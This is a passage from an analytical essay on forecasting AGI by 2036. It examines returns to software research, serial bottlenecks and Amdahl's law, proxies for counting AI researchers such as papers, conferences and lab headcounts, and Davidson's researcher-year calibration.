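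| Kind of software | Returns to research (m) | Gain in efficiency from doubling research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 (central estimate) | 1.8 times |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.8 to 5.4 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.4 to 12.8 times |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 | 2.4 to 119 times |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.2 to 8.5 times |

Of the four intervals, only the one for SAT solvers excludes 1. Chess has the best data, from the open-source program Stockfish, and its estimate is below 1. The link between research and progress in chess is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues call it weak evidence because they cannot correct for endogeneity, such as the possibility that progress also attracts research. They also warn that dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research probably overstates returns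 in chess substantially. The figure of 5.2 for chips comes from the same calculation, so it may also be too high.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 for returns and cites Erdil and colleagues for values of about that size across domains, including vision and chess. Their estimate for chess alone is noticeably lower. The model allows about one order of magnitude of uncertainty in the parameter behind the default. If that means a tenfold range centred on the default, returns could be from 0.4 to 4.

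These estimates also depend on whose research one counts. Davidson cites an OpenAI study that found that the computation needed to match a given result on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, fell 44-fold in seven years. If cumulative research grew by 11% a year, it about doubled in that time, and returns were about 5.2. Returns of 1.25 would require cumulative research to have grown 21-fold, or by 54% a year, to produce the same progress. That rate might fit a fast-growing specialty, but it doesn't fit AI research as a whole. A forecaster who combined returns of 1.25 with growth of 11% would expect software efficiency to improve by only 14% a year.

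The measured rate of improvement is far higher than that, though very uncertain. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates of returns fall on both sides of 1, and that some assume software efficiency triples each year. Daniel Eth and Davidson have argued that this is too slow. The newsletter post's best guess is a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Epoch AI thinks correcting this rate should raise estimated returns several-fold, but by its own definition of returns, going from threefold to tenfold with the same growth in research would raise them by a factor of ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. In the other direction, Parker Whitfill has argued that one of the main statistical estimates might overstate the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, because it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time.

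Much of the measured progress may come from using earlier discoveries with more compute, rather than from new research. Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from the LSTM to a modern transformer. Most of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers made each discovery once, and its value kept growing as developers used more compute, so crediting all of that growth to later research makes the returns to research look too high.

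The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the large figure depends on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the estimates in general. Those estimates come from a period when software and compute improved together, so it is hard to tell how much progress either would have produced alone.

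Epoch AI suggests that better data may explain most software progress, and notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars on it. A count of AI researchers would leave out many of the people who produce training data, so R omits part of the work behind the measured gains. If that work has grown faster than the number of researchers, the estimated returns are again too high.

### Returns above and below one

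For a count of human researcher-years, returns of 1 are not a special threshold. Each 1% of added research raises efficiency by 0.8% when m is 0.8 and by about 2% when m is 2, and the next 1% adds the same percentage again. Counting percentage rises in research requires only that φ be below 1, which holds for every value in the table, including the 6.90 at the top of the range for SAT solvers. An estimate below 1 is therefore not evidence that AI research is about to stall, nor does an estimate above 1 mean that progress will accelerate while people do the work.

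The value 1 matters if AI systems do the research and better software increases their number. Suppose the size of this automated workforce is proportional to A, with hardware held fixed. Doubling cumulative research then multiplies the workforce by 2^m, so each doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. Each doubling takes 16% less time than the last if m is 1.25, and 13% more if m is 0.825, the estimate for chess. At the ends of the range implied by *GATE*, each doubling takes 52% longer than the last or an eighth as long.

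Since a trial is a 1% rise in cumulative research, the number of trials per calendar year would keep rising in the first case and fall in the second. A modest error in m, equal to the difference between the value for computer chess and the default in *GATE*, is enough to change the direction. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, judges returns comfortably high enough for acceleration if a shortage of compute doesn't set a hard limit. Epoch AI considers acceleration possible but leans against it, mainly because it expects compute to be a strong constraint.

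Existing estimates may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for this purpose. They track the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that nobody knows whether research has similar returns for both. If the compute needed to run systems fell more slowly than the compute needed to train them, the automated workforce would grow more slowly than these estimates imply.

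## Serial bottlenecks and the case for calendar years

A count of researcher-years treats a hundred people working for one year as equal to one person working for a hundred years. The two are often not equal, because research builds on earlier results. The hundred people have almost no time to use the result of an experiment that finishes in December, while the one person can build on it in later years. If most of the work towards AGI has to happen in sequence, adding researchers in a given year brings AGI little closer, which favours counting calendar years.

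### Where research has to wait

Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose a project needs twenty rounds of experiments, run one after another, and each round lasts three months. The project takes five years, however many people join it. The team could save time by starting later rounds before the earlier results are in. If each later round has ten possible designs, and the right one depends on the previous result, they could run the first round and all ten versions of the second together. That completes two rounds in three months but takes eleven experiments instead of two. Completing three rounds in three months takes 111. Extra staff can therefore shorten the project, but each further round completed in the same three months requires about ten times as many experiments.

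New researchers also need training. If a doctorate takes five years and nobody leaves, 41% of the staff in a field growing by 11% a year have been there for less time than a doctorate takes. At 4.3% a year, the share is 19%. A fast-growing field may therefore get less from each person than a slow-growing one.

Sometimes a field has to wait for progress elsewhere. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum essay on how much extra resources help with different problems, gives teleportation as an extreme case. Even if physics allows it, nobody knows where to begin, and someone who wanted to work on it might do best to study another part of physics. AI researchers in the 1960s had a better idea of where to begin, but they depended on computer chips, which improved mostly through other people's work.

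The longest single experiments in current AI development are the training runs of the largest models. Epoch AI studied 38 language models that were among the five largest when published, and found that training time has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach a limit with a central estimate of 8.6 months and an interval from 6.1 to 14.2.

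The limit exists because a developer who starts early commits to older chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, which makes 4.05-fold together. In a simple version of the calculation, a run of T years that must finish by a fixed date is worth

T / 4.05^T.

This is highest when T is 1/ln 4.05 ≈ 0.715 years, or about 8.6 months. If chips and algorithms improved twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the best T would halve. Faster progress therefore shortens this wait, so it is a poor example of a delay that can't be reduced.

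Construction takes longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt data centre at about two years, which delays developers only if they didn't order the computing power that far ahead. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 29-fold in the time it takes to build one such data centre.

Neither delay is long compared with Davidson's sixteen-year forecast period. In that time, a developer could complete 22 consecutive training runs of 8.6 months each, or build seven data centres one after another. These delays would rule out AGI by 2036 only if AGI needed many more rounds than that, and the person in isolation cannot know how many it needs.

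### The parallelisation penalty

To include these losses in the Jones equation, put an exponent, λ (lambda), on the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

The parallelisation penalty is the loss of output per person when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1 there is no loss. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times the staff produces ten times the output, so a hundred people achieve as much in one year as one person does in ten, if we ignore the effect of progress on later research. The exponent λ can also represent other losses from crowding, such as two teams making the same discovery.

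With no penalty, the 22,400 AI researchers of 2019 did 2,240 times as much effective research as the ten of 1956. With λ at 0.5 they did 47 times as much, and with λ at 0.1 only 2.2 times.

Davidson notes that an exponent of this kind would not change the results of his researcher-year forecast. If the number of researchers grows at a steady exponential rate, the effective amount of research grows at λ times that rate. With λ at 0.5, AI gets 5.2 trials a year instead of 10.5, and a typical field gets 2.1 instead of 4.2. The forecast depends only on the ratio between the two fields, which is about 2.5 in either case, so the chance of AGI by 2036 stays at 8%.

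The cancellation isn't exact for a young field. Davidson's derivation adds up research as if exponential growth had been going on forever. If the count begins in 1956 instead, a severe penalty makes the early years matter more, because the later ones no longer dwarf them. The next table compares AI in 2020–2036 with a typical field at the same age:

| λ | 1% rises in effective research, AI | 1% rises, typical field | Ratio |
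|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 71 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 43 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 26 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 22 | 22 | 1.0 |

A moderate penalty takes away little of AI's advantage from fast growth, whereas a severe one removes most of it.

The penalty must also be equally severe in both fields. If λ is 1 in a typical field but 0.5 in AI, perhaps because so many new people arrived at once, AI gets only 1.2 times as many trials as a typical field, and the forecast falls from 8% to 5%. If AI's λ is about 40% of the typical value, AI gets no more trials than a typical field, and the forecast returns to 4.2%. If λ is instead 1 in AI and 0.5 elsewhere, the forecast rises to 11%. Someone who thinks Davidson overstates the value of AI's growth therefore has to argue that AI research is harder to divide among many people than other research, not just that research in general is hard to divide.

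### A ceiling on the speed-up

A constant λ allows unlimited gains, because every fourfold increase in staff brings the same percentage improvement. Amdahl's law has a ceiling. The computer architect Gene Amdahl was concerned with how much faster a program runs on many processors, and the same reasoning applies to a project with many workers. If a share s of the work is strictly sequential and N workers divide the rest perfectly, the project goes faster by a factor of

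1 / (s + (1−s)/N).

If 10% of the work is sequential, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast. Adding more workers can never make the project more than ten times as fast, because the sequential tenth takes as long as before.

The penalty therefore gets worse as a project grows. Doubling the workers from one to two raises speed by 82%, from ten to twenty by 31%, and from a hundred to two hundred by 4%. The equivalent values of λ are 0.86, 0.39 and 0.06. This is a reason to expect a lower λ in AI than in other fields, since a field that grows unusually fast gets close to its ceiling sooner.

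How much weight the serial-bottleneck argument deserves depends on whether AGI is one project or the product of many. Amdahl's law applies to a fixed piece of work. If the 22,400 researchers of 2019 had all been working on the Dartmouth programme, and a tenth of it were sequential, adding more researchers would barely have sped it up. In reality, they were working on thousands of problems in parallel, many of which didn't exist in 1956. A larger field can try more routes to AGI even when it cannot speed up any one of them. More routes raise the chance that one is short, but they don't help if every route contains the same long sequence of steps.

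### If extra researchers added nothing

At λ = 0, the number of researchers drops out of the equation and progress depends only on time and on past progress. This looks like the ideal case for counting calendar years, but it doesn't lead to Davidson's calendar-year forecast. With φ below 1, the solution is

A = k t^m, where m = 1/(1−φ)

and t is the number of years since research began. A 1% rise in elapsed time now does what a 1% rise in cumulative research did before. If φ is 0.5, for example, technology improves by a factor of 1.56 between the field's 64th year and its 80th. The next improvement of that size takes 20 years, and the one after that takes 25.

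If each 1% increase in progress is a trial with the same chance of producing AGI, the chance per calendar year falls as the field ages. The field gets 70 trials in its second year, 1.6 in its 65th, and about one a year by the time it is 100 years old.

The resulting forecast is much lower than 4.2%. If we keep Davidson's 25% chance of success in the first century and start counting at the end of year one, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.2%. If we start at the end of year ten, to avoid crowding so many trials into the early years, it is 2.5%. Someone who believes that only elapsed time matters, and that ideas get harder to find, should therefore put the chance of AGI by 2036 below the calendar-year forecast.

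A fixed chance per year follows only if λ is 0 and φ is exactly 1. Technology then improves by the same percentage every year, however many researchers there are. Charles Jones ruled out φ = 1 because the number of researchers had grown without any acceleration in technology, but that argument fails if the number of researchers has no effect. Steady trends can determine only the ratio λ/(1−φ). The figures for computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* give φ = 0.81 if λ is 1 and φ = 0.90 if λ is 0.5, but they also fit the case in which λ is 0 and φ is 1. The trouble with that last case is that it implies ten people in 2019 would have advanced AI as much as 22,400 did.

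A better defence of counting calendar years needs no value for λ or φ. The completion times behind Davidson's 1/300 already include whatever delays past fields suffered from training people, waiting for results and duplicating work. Calendar years therefore summarise these delays well for any new field whose effort grows at a typical rate. AI's effort has grown faster than that, so keeping the calendar-year forecast requires a reason to think the extra growth was wasted.

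### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics offers a rare set of dates for many separate problems. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) records when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved, using a list made in 2014 and updated in 2020. It includes conjectures that were still open by using a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a survival-analysis method that counts the years a case has lasted so far without assuming when it will end. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. This corresponds to a 0.6% chance of resolution each year, which is about the same for old and new conjectures. Davidson's figure of 1 in 170 comes from this estimate.

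*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that if mathematicians prove a constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, returns to mathematical effort must be roughly logarithmic. But we would also expect a constant annual rate if only calendar time mattered. Under steady growth, calendar years and researcher-years give the same forecast, so we can't use this observation to choose between them.

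It does count against giving every mathematician-year an equal chance of resolving a given conjecture, because the annual chance would then rise over a conjecture's lifetime as the number of mathematicians grew. Even this conclusion assumes that the effort per conjecture grew, which may not be true if the number of open problems grew as fast as the profession.

The data also fit poorly with the view that only elapsed time matters and φ is below 1, since a conjecture's annual chance of being solved should then fall with age. But the average chance could stay constant while the chance for individual conjectures changes. Mathematicians tend to solve the easy ones first, so the old conjectures that remain are harder and have a lower average rate of resolution. If growing effort raised the chance of solving each remaining conjecture, the two effects could cancel.

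AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort the result, which applies only to conjectures remembered as notable. A conjecture that someone proves within a month may never become famous, so the list could understate how often conjectures are resolved early. The study also groups conjectures by age, so it combines the fiftieth year of an eighteenth-century problem with the fiftieth year of a twentieth-century one. Comparing problems of the same age in different centuries would better test the effect of having more mathematicians.

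A sudden change in effort would be even better, and AI may be providing one. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten further mathematical advances by its then unreleased model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These advances came after the period covered by the conjecture data, and they can't be used to calculate a new annual rate, because announcements of successes leave out the problems a model failed to solve. But if the rate for a fixed list of old problems rose sharply within a few years, elapsed time alone would be a poor explanation. The lesson might not extend far beyond mathematics, because proofs don't require laboratories or construction.

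### Weighting the years before 1956

For a count that starts in 5000 BC, Davidson gives ancient years less weight than modern ones. His three sets of weights, scaled so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial, give these results with a first-trial probability of 1/300:

| Weight given to each year | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | Average early year, as a share of a modern one | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
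|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 168 | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Percentage growth of the world economy | 220 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Percentage growth of French GDP per person | 139 | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The last row is his measure of technological progress. He chose France because it has usable data and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He considers this measure the most relevant of the three but the hardest to estimate. The choice of measure makes little difference, because in each case the early start has the same effect as starting in 1956 with a somewhat lower first-trial probability. With 139 early failures, for example, the chance for the first year after Dartmouth is 1/439 instead of 1/300.

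Weighting by population assumes that twice as many people make twice as much progress, which contradicts the claim that extra people add nothing. Anyone who accepts that weighting for the Bronze Age needs a reason to stop using it in 1956, after which the number of AI researchers rose about two-thousandfold. The growth-based weights offer a possible reason, because they measure progress rather than the number of people working on it. Growth rates in advanced economies have changed far less since 1956 than the number of AI researchers has. But steady overall economic growth doesn't imply steady progress in AI.

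### Bottlenecks that move

Better tools can remove the step that used to hold up a project, so any fixed value of λ is suspect over a long period. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the Jones equation) offers a way to calculate this effect in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and assumes that a laboratory spends a fixed budget as well as it can. In his model, plenty of output on one task only partly compensates for too little on another.

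In the strictest case, where the scarcest task sets the pace, his formula reduces to Amdahl's law. Let γ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and let C be how many times cheaper machines are than people at those tasks. Compared with a laboratory that uses only people, research goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1−γ) + γ/C).

If machines do 90% of the tasks, even unlimited machine work makes research at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit rises to a hundred times. The limit also depends on how strict the bottleneck is. In a milder version of the model, with Jones's measure of bottleneck strength set to −1, automating 90% of the tasks allows a hundredfold gain.

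Making machines better at the tasks they already do therefore has a diminishing effect on progress. Benjamin Jones finds that if machines account for 30% of research spending, making them 1% more productive raises the rate of progress by 0.3% in the short run. Their share of spending falls as they get better at the same tasks and rises when they take over new ones. A sequential share of 10% today could fall to 1% in twenty years, but only if people find ways to automate the tasks that slow research down.

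This supports the reply to the serial argument less directly than it seems. In the model, the laboratory can speed up the human tasks by paying for more people, but hiring can't shorten a five-year medical follow-up. Researchers would need to replace the wait, for instance with an early blood marker that predicts the five-year result. In AI, small experiments that reliably predict the results of large ones would have a similar effect, because researchers could choose the next design without waiting for a full training run.

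Removing one delay may also expose another. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that proofs, once scarce, could arrive faster than people can review and absorb them. Mathematicians would still have to decide which results matter and how to present them. If later work depends on people understanding earlier proofs, doubling the number of proofs would do little to speed up that work until reviewing also became faster.

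## How the number of AI researchers is measured

To count researcher-years, a forecaster needs the number of people doing AI research in every year since 1956 and the share of their time they spent on it. No data series has these figures, so forecasters rely on proxies such as paper counts, conference attendance, online job profiles and company staff numbers.

A proxy can miscount researchers badly and still give the right growth rate. If a database covers half of all AI researchers every year, its count grows exactly as fast as the field. The growth rate is wrong when coverage changes. If a database covers 50% of researchers in one year and 70% ten years later, the field appears to grow by 3.4% a year even if its size stays the same.

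### The evidence in 2021

When Davidson looked for a growth rate, his sources suggested anything from 3% to 21% a year:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at the largest AI conferences | 2011–2018 | 21% |
| People who published AI research | 2018–2019 | 19% |
| Tencent's estimate of 200,000 researchers, compared with ten in 1956 | 1956–2017 | 17% |
| The 22,400 people who published in 2019, compared with ten in 1956 | 1956–2019 | 13% |
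| Peer-reviewed AI papers (AI Index 2019) | 20 years | 11.4% |
| All AI publications (OECD) | 1980–2019 | 9% |
| All AI publications (OECD) | Last ten years of the series | 3% |

He also cites an unpublished article in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the growth rate between 3% and 12%.

Two of the rates in the table start from the ten people planned for at Dartmouth, which is only a guess at how many worked on AI in 1956. If the true number was a hundred, growth to 22,400 by 2019 was 9.0% a year instead of 13%. The growth rate also depends on the period chosen. The two OECD figures imply that publications grew by about 11% a year until 2009 and then slowed sharply, while conference attendance boomed during much of the following decade.

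Davidson preferred the 11.4% growth rate from the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University, and used 11% in his central forecast. This was a sensible choice among poor options, because a twenty-year average smooths out short booms and doesn't require a guess about 1956. But it measures growth in papers, and he wanted growth in the number of researchers, ideally adjusted for their quality.

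### Papers and their authors

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. The number grew by an average of 8.8% a year, but by only 6.3% in the final year. On this evidence, an annual growth rate of 11% now looks somewhat high for the field as a whole.

The new figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones, however. Since 2025, the AI Index has taken its data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. The Index counts preprints, books and dissertations as well as peer-reviewed papers, but only those in English. Software identifies the AI publications using information such as the title and abstract, so the total can rise because researchers elsewhere in computer science have started using AI methods.

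Reclassification can add only a limited amount of growth, because AI already accounts for 40.9% of computer science publications in the catalogue. If AI publications kept growing 5% a year faster than computer science as a whole, they would make up all of it in about 18 years. Before extending such a trend to 2036, a forecaster should check how much of it comes from reclassification.

To get from papers to people, one needs two more quantities:

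authors = papers × authors per paper / papers per author.

Suppose the number of papers grows by 8.8% a year, the average number of authors per paper by 2%, and the average number of papers per author by 4%. The number of authors then grows by only 6.7% a year. The paper count overstates growth in the number of authors in this example because each person appears on more papers. It would understate that growth if authors per paper stayed constant and each person published less.

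Publication data probably miss a growing share of companies' AI research because of secrecy. Companies produced 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but wrote only 11.5% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' type of institution is known. Their contribution to the hundred most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies might have done less important research in those years, but they were also withholding more details of their leading models.

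Counts of other research outputs, such as patents, give very different growth rates. The number of AI patents granted each year rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, or by about 29% a year. China accounted for most of these, including 74% of the 2024 total, and patent law differs between countries, so the growth in patents is weak evidence that the number of inventors also grew by 29% a year.

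Counting distinct authors avoids the problem of papers per author but requires deciding who qualifies as an AI researcher. Davidson's figure for 2019 was 22,400 people. The AI Index now uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors from papers, data repositories and new models. Zeki lists 220,520 in the United States in 2025 and about 523,000 across 21 countries. Its broader definition probably accounts for most of the 69% annual growth between Davidson's figure and the 21-country total. Healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialisms in the Zeki data, so the total includes many people who apply AI to medicine and may do little to bring AGI closer.

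A count of authors also leaves out people who publish nothing, and it gives the same weight to someone who helped with one paper as to someone who works on AI full time. If more outsiders help with AI papers each year, the number of distinct authors will grow faster than the number of researcher-years.

The Zeki data exclude talent in China, which is a serious gap. China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, but the authors' country was unknown for 39.3% of the total. Among publications with a known country, China's share was about 29%.

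### Conferences and doctorates

Total attendance at the AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks was about 101,000 in 2025. NeurIPS, the largest, had 26,380 attendees, while two other leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, had 11,040 and 8,000. Someone who went to all three is counted three times. The total also includes recruiters, students and curious people, so attendance tends to rise faster than the number of researchers when AI is fashionable.

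Attendance at ICML spiked in 2021, probably because the conference was online. Stanford HAI, whose totals combine in-person and virtual attendance, warns that virtual attendance is difficult to measure. A growth rate calculated from before the pandemic to after it may therefore compare different kinds of attendance.

Submissions to these conferences track research work more closely, since someone has to write each paper. But authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so one paper can count several times. If authors resubmit every rejected paper until a conference accepts it, the number of submissions per year settles at the number of new papers per year divided by the acceptance rate. With 10,000 new papers a year and an acceptance rate of 30%, conferences receive about 33,000 submissions a year. If the acceptance rate falls to 25%, submissions rise by 20% to 40,000, even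 though researchers are writing no more papers than before. Submissions can also overstate growth when work moves from journals to conferences.

Doctorates are a better sign of serious training, but they measure how many people enter the field each year rather than how many work in it. If universities doubled the number of AI doctorates they award each year and kept it there, the workforce would take a whole career to reach its new size. After many years of steady growth, annual doctorates and the workforce would grow at the same rate, but during a boom doctorates grow faster.

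A doctorate is also a poor test of who does AI research. Only 42% of the authors and inventors that Zeki identifies in the United States have one, and only 18.5% of those in India. A count of doctorates will understate growth in the number of researchers if companies increasingly hire people without doctorates, and overstate it if more graduates leave research for other work.

### Professional profiles

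*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a data brief from the European think tank Interface, uses online profiles and job postings collected by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. It covers more than 1.6 million AI professionals as of September 2025, about 70 times as many as the 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019.

Interface divides the AI workforce into people with some knowledge of AI, software and data professionals, and AI researchers and engineers. Germany has nearly 25,000 people in the first group, more than 75,000 in the second and more than 17,000 in the third, so researchers and engineers make up only about 15% of the total. In San Francisco, they make up 14%. Interface's count of German researchers and engineers is about a third of the 48,520 authors and inventors that Zeki finds in the country. Counts of AI researchers in the same place and year can therefore differ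 greatly between databases.

The growth rates in profile data vary just as much. Interface reports that the European Union's AI workforce doubled between 2016 and 2023, which is 10.4% a year and close to Davidson's 11%. In the United Arab Emirates, the number of LinkedIn members adding AI skills to their profiles rose 80-fold between 2016 and 2025, or by about 63% a year. Adding a skill takes only a minute, and people who already have AI skills begin to list them when employers start looking for them. People who have used a chatbot at work may also list AI skills.

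The European figure is more useful because it measures a workforce, but that workforce also includes software and data staff. The figure matches the growth in researchers only if researchers' share of the workforce stayed constant.

Like Zeki, Interface leaves out China's domestic workforce, which affects measured growth as well as the total. A researcher who moves from California to Shanghai drops out of both counts, although the number of researchers worldwide hasn't changed. Interface finds that the share of AI professionals with a Chinese education is falling in several major hubs and attributes this partly to Beijing's efforts to bring them home. If so, profile data understate worldwide growth.

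### Laboratory staff and wages

Staff numbers at the companies building the largest general-purpose models have grown much faster than any measure of the whole field. In 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770, and Anthropic from 85 at the start of the year to 300. Cohere, another developer of language models, had grown from 150 to 275.

By June 2026, Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), a news summary. The source is weak, and the number doesn't come from audited accounts, because the company's draft stock-market filing was still confidential. If the number is about right, Anthropic's staff tripled each year for two and a half years.

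Total staff will overstate the growth in researchers at any laboratory that is turning into a large business, because a company with products to sell also needs salespeople, lawyers and customer support. Suppose that 70% of Anthropic's employees did research when it had 300 and 30% did when it had 5,000. Its research staff would have grown from 210 to 1,500, or by a factor of 2.2 a year, while its total staff grew by a factor of 3.1 a year. The actual shares could be quite different.

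The most careful attempt to assemble such data has the same problem. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected staff estimates from PitchBook, a financial-data company, for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all ending in 2024. PitchBook gives a figure about once a year and doesn't separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu point out that this does no harm if the ratio between the two groups stays constant, which seems unlikely over a decade in which OpenAI went from a non-profit laboratory to the maker of ChatGPT.

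Adding the four companies' headcounts together would create another error. Anthropic and DeepSeek enter the data as new firms, but their first employees weren't necessarily new to AI. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, Anthropic's staff grows but the total number of AI researchers doesn't. The companies were also included because they succeeded, and successful young companies almost always grow rapidly.

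Spending on staff provides a partial check on staff numbers, because dividing it by average pay gives the number of employees. If spending on staff rises by 80% and average pay by 20%, the number of employees has risen by 50%. Whitfill and Wu instead divide spending on staff by their estimates of staff numbers to find average pay. They take the spending figures from financial statements for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the remaining years and companies, they estimate pay from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assume that salary makes up 40% of total compensation.

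Research effort could also be measured by the wage bill, assuming companies pay more for people who achieve more. This would adjust for quality, which a headcount can't do. But pay also rises when rich companies compete for the same few people, and a researcher whose salary doubles in a bidding war doesn't produce twice as many ideas. In a boom, the wage bill therefore overstates the growth of research effort, probably by more than a headcount does.

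### Choosing whom to count

Growth estimates for the whole field are more consistent than Davidson's range suggests. Publications have grown by about 9% a year and Europe's AI workforce by about 10%, though both figures could be off by several percentage points. The much higher rates come from data on leading companies, conferences and self-reported skills. The main uncertainty is therefore whether to count all AI research as work on AGI or only research aimed at general systems.

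Publication counts can't establish how many researchers contribute to AGI. Stanford HAI classifies 34,210 of the 2024 publications, or 13% of the total, as work on generative AI and reports that this category is growing sharply. But a paper on generative AI may only apply an existing model to a new task, while a paper on computer vision may contain an idea that later improves general systems. Counting only company staff gives a narrower measure, but it leaves out the university research that companies rely on. Universities still produce most of the highly cited papers.

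Changes in researchers' average quality raise a similar problem. If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, but an influx of newcomers lowers the average researcher's output by 2% a year, effective research grows by 8.8%. Davidson's 4.3% for a typical field is growth in the effective number of researchers, whereas his 11% comes from an unadjusted count of papers, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

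A forecaster must also estimate how much work researchers did before the data begin, because each trial is a 1% rise in the cumulative total. The forecaster might measure work by AI Index publications and assume that they continue to grow by 8.8% a year. If they had always grown at that rate, the total up to 2024 would be 12.4 times the number published in 2024. Counting only publications since 2013 gives 7.9 times. With the smaller total, 2025 contains 13.0 trials instead of 8.5. The error shrinks as new work accumulates, but the forecaster would still count 133 trials instead of 102 from 2025 to 2036.

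Earlier work matters even more for a small group that is growing quickly. Imagine a field of 500,000 researchers growing by 11% a year. It includes 5,000 people at the leading laboratories, whose number grows by 50% a year. Assume that both rates have held for a long time and will continue:

| New work | Past work included | Researcher-years so far | 1% steps next year | 1% steps in 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
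| Whole field | Whole field | 5.0 million | 10.5 | 168 |
| Leading laboratories | Leading laboratories | 15,000 | 41 | 652 |
| Leading laboratories | Whole field | 5.0 million | 0.15 | 109 |

The same 5,000 people at the leading laboratories, growing in number at the same rate, can produce a much higher or lower count of steps depending on whether earlier research outside the laboratories counts as progress towards AGI. If it doesn't count, the laboratories produce almost four times as many steps as the whole field. If it does, they produce almost none next year, and 76 of their 109 steps come in the last four years.

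Growth of 50% a year also can't last for the whole forecast period, because after about 15 years the leading laboratories would employ more researchers than the entire field they belong to. If their growth fell to 11% after five years, they would complete 416 steps in sixteen years instead of 652, which is still about two and a half times as many as the whole field.

For a count of only the leading AI laboratories, the 4.3% average growth rate for all US research may not be a suitable comparison. The teams that eventually built other ambitious technologies may have grown much faster than that, which would make rapid growth at the leading laboratories less unusual than it looks.

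## From researcher growth to a probability of AGI

The growth rate determines how many 1% steps AI research takes each year. To turn steps into a forecast, Davidson also needs the chance that a single step produces AGI. He works backwards to this chance from his calendar-year forecast, though he could have estimated it from the number of researcher-years that past technologies took. He reasons that a field growing at an ordinary rate should get the same forecast in either unit, and that a faster-growing field should get a higher probability in researcher-years than in calendar years.

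### The calibration, step by step

Davidson first chooses the growth rate at which the calendar-year forecast would have seemed right. He uses 4.3% a year, the long-run average for US research. At this reference rate, a field takes about 4.23 steps a year.

He then sets the chance per step so that a field growing at 4.3% a year gets the same 4.2% forecast whether he counts steps or calendar years. The calendar-year forecast starts from a first-trial probability of 1/300, which is equivalent to 299 imaginary years of failure. At 4.23 steps a year, these become 1,265 imaginary failed steps, so the first step has a 1 in 1,266 chance of producing AGI.

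Finally, he puts in AI's actual growth, which he estimates at 11%. AI research then takes 10.5 steps a year, or 671 by 2020 and another 168 by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

168/(1,265+671+168) = 168/2,104, or 8.0%.

The same calculation is easier to follow in "typical years", where one typical year is the number of steps that a field growing at 4.3% takes in a year. AI research gets through

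ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5

typical years in each calendar year. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159 and the next 16 years as about 40, which gives 40/(299+159+40), or about 8%. Davidson's own figure, before rounding, is 7.9%.

The starting belief, expressed as an amount of work, is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by the time cumulative research reaches about 290,000 times its 1956 level. At 11% growth, the total had reached about 800 times that level by 2020 and would reach about 4,200 times by 2036.

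### More steps ahead, more failures behind

AI gets 2.5 times as many steps as a typical field, but its forecast is only 1.9 times as high, because its past failures multiply too. Changing the past and future steps one at a time separates the two effects:

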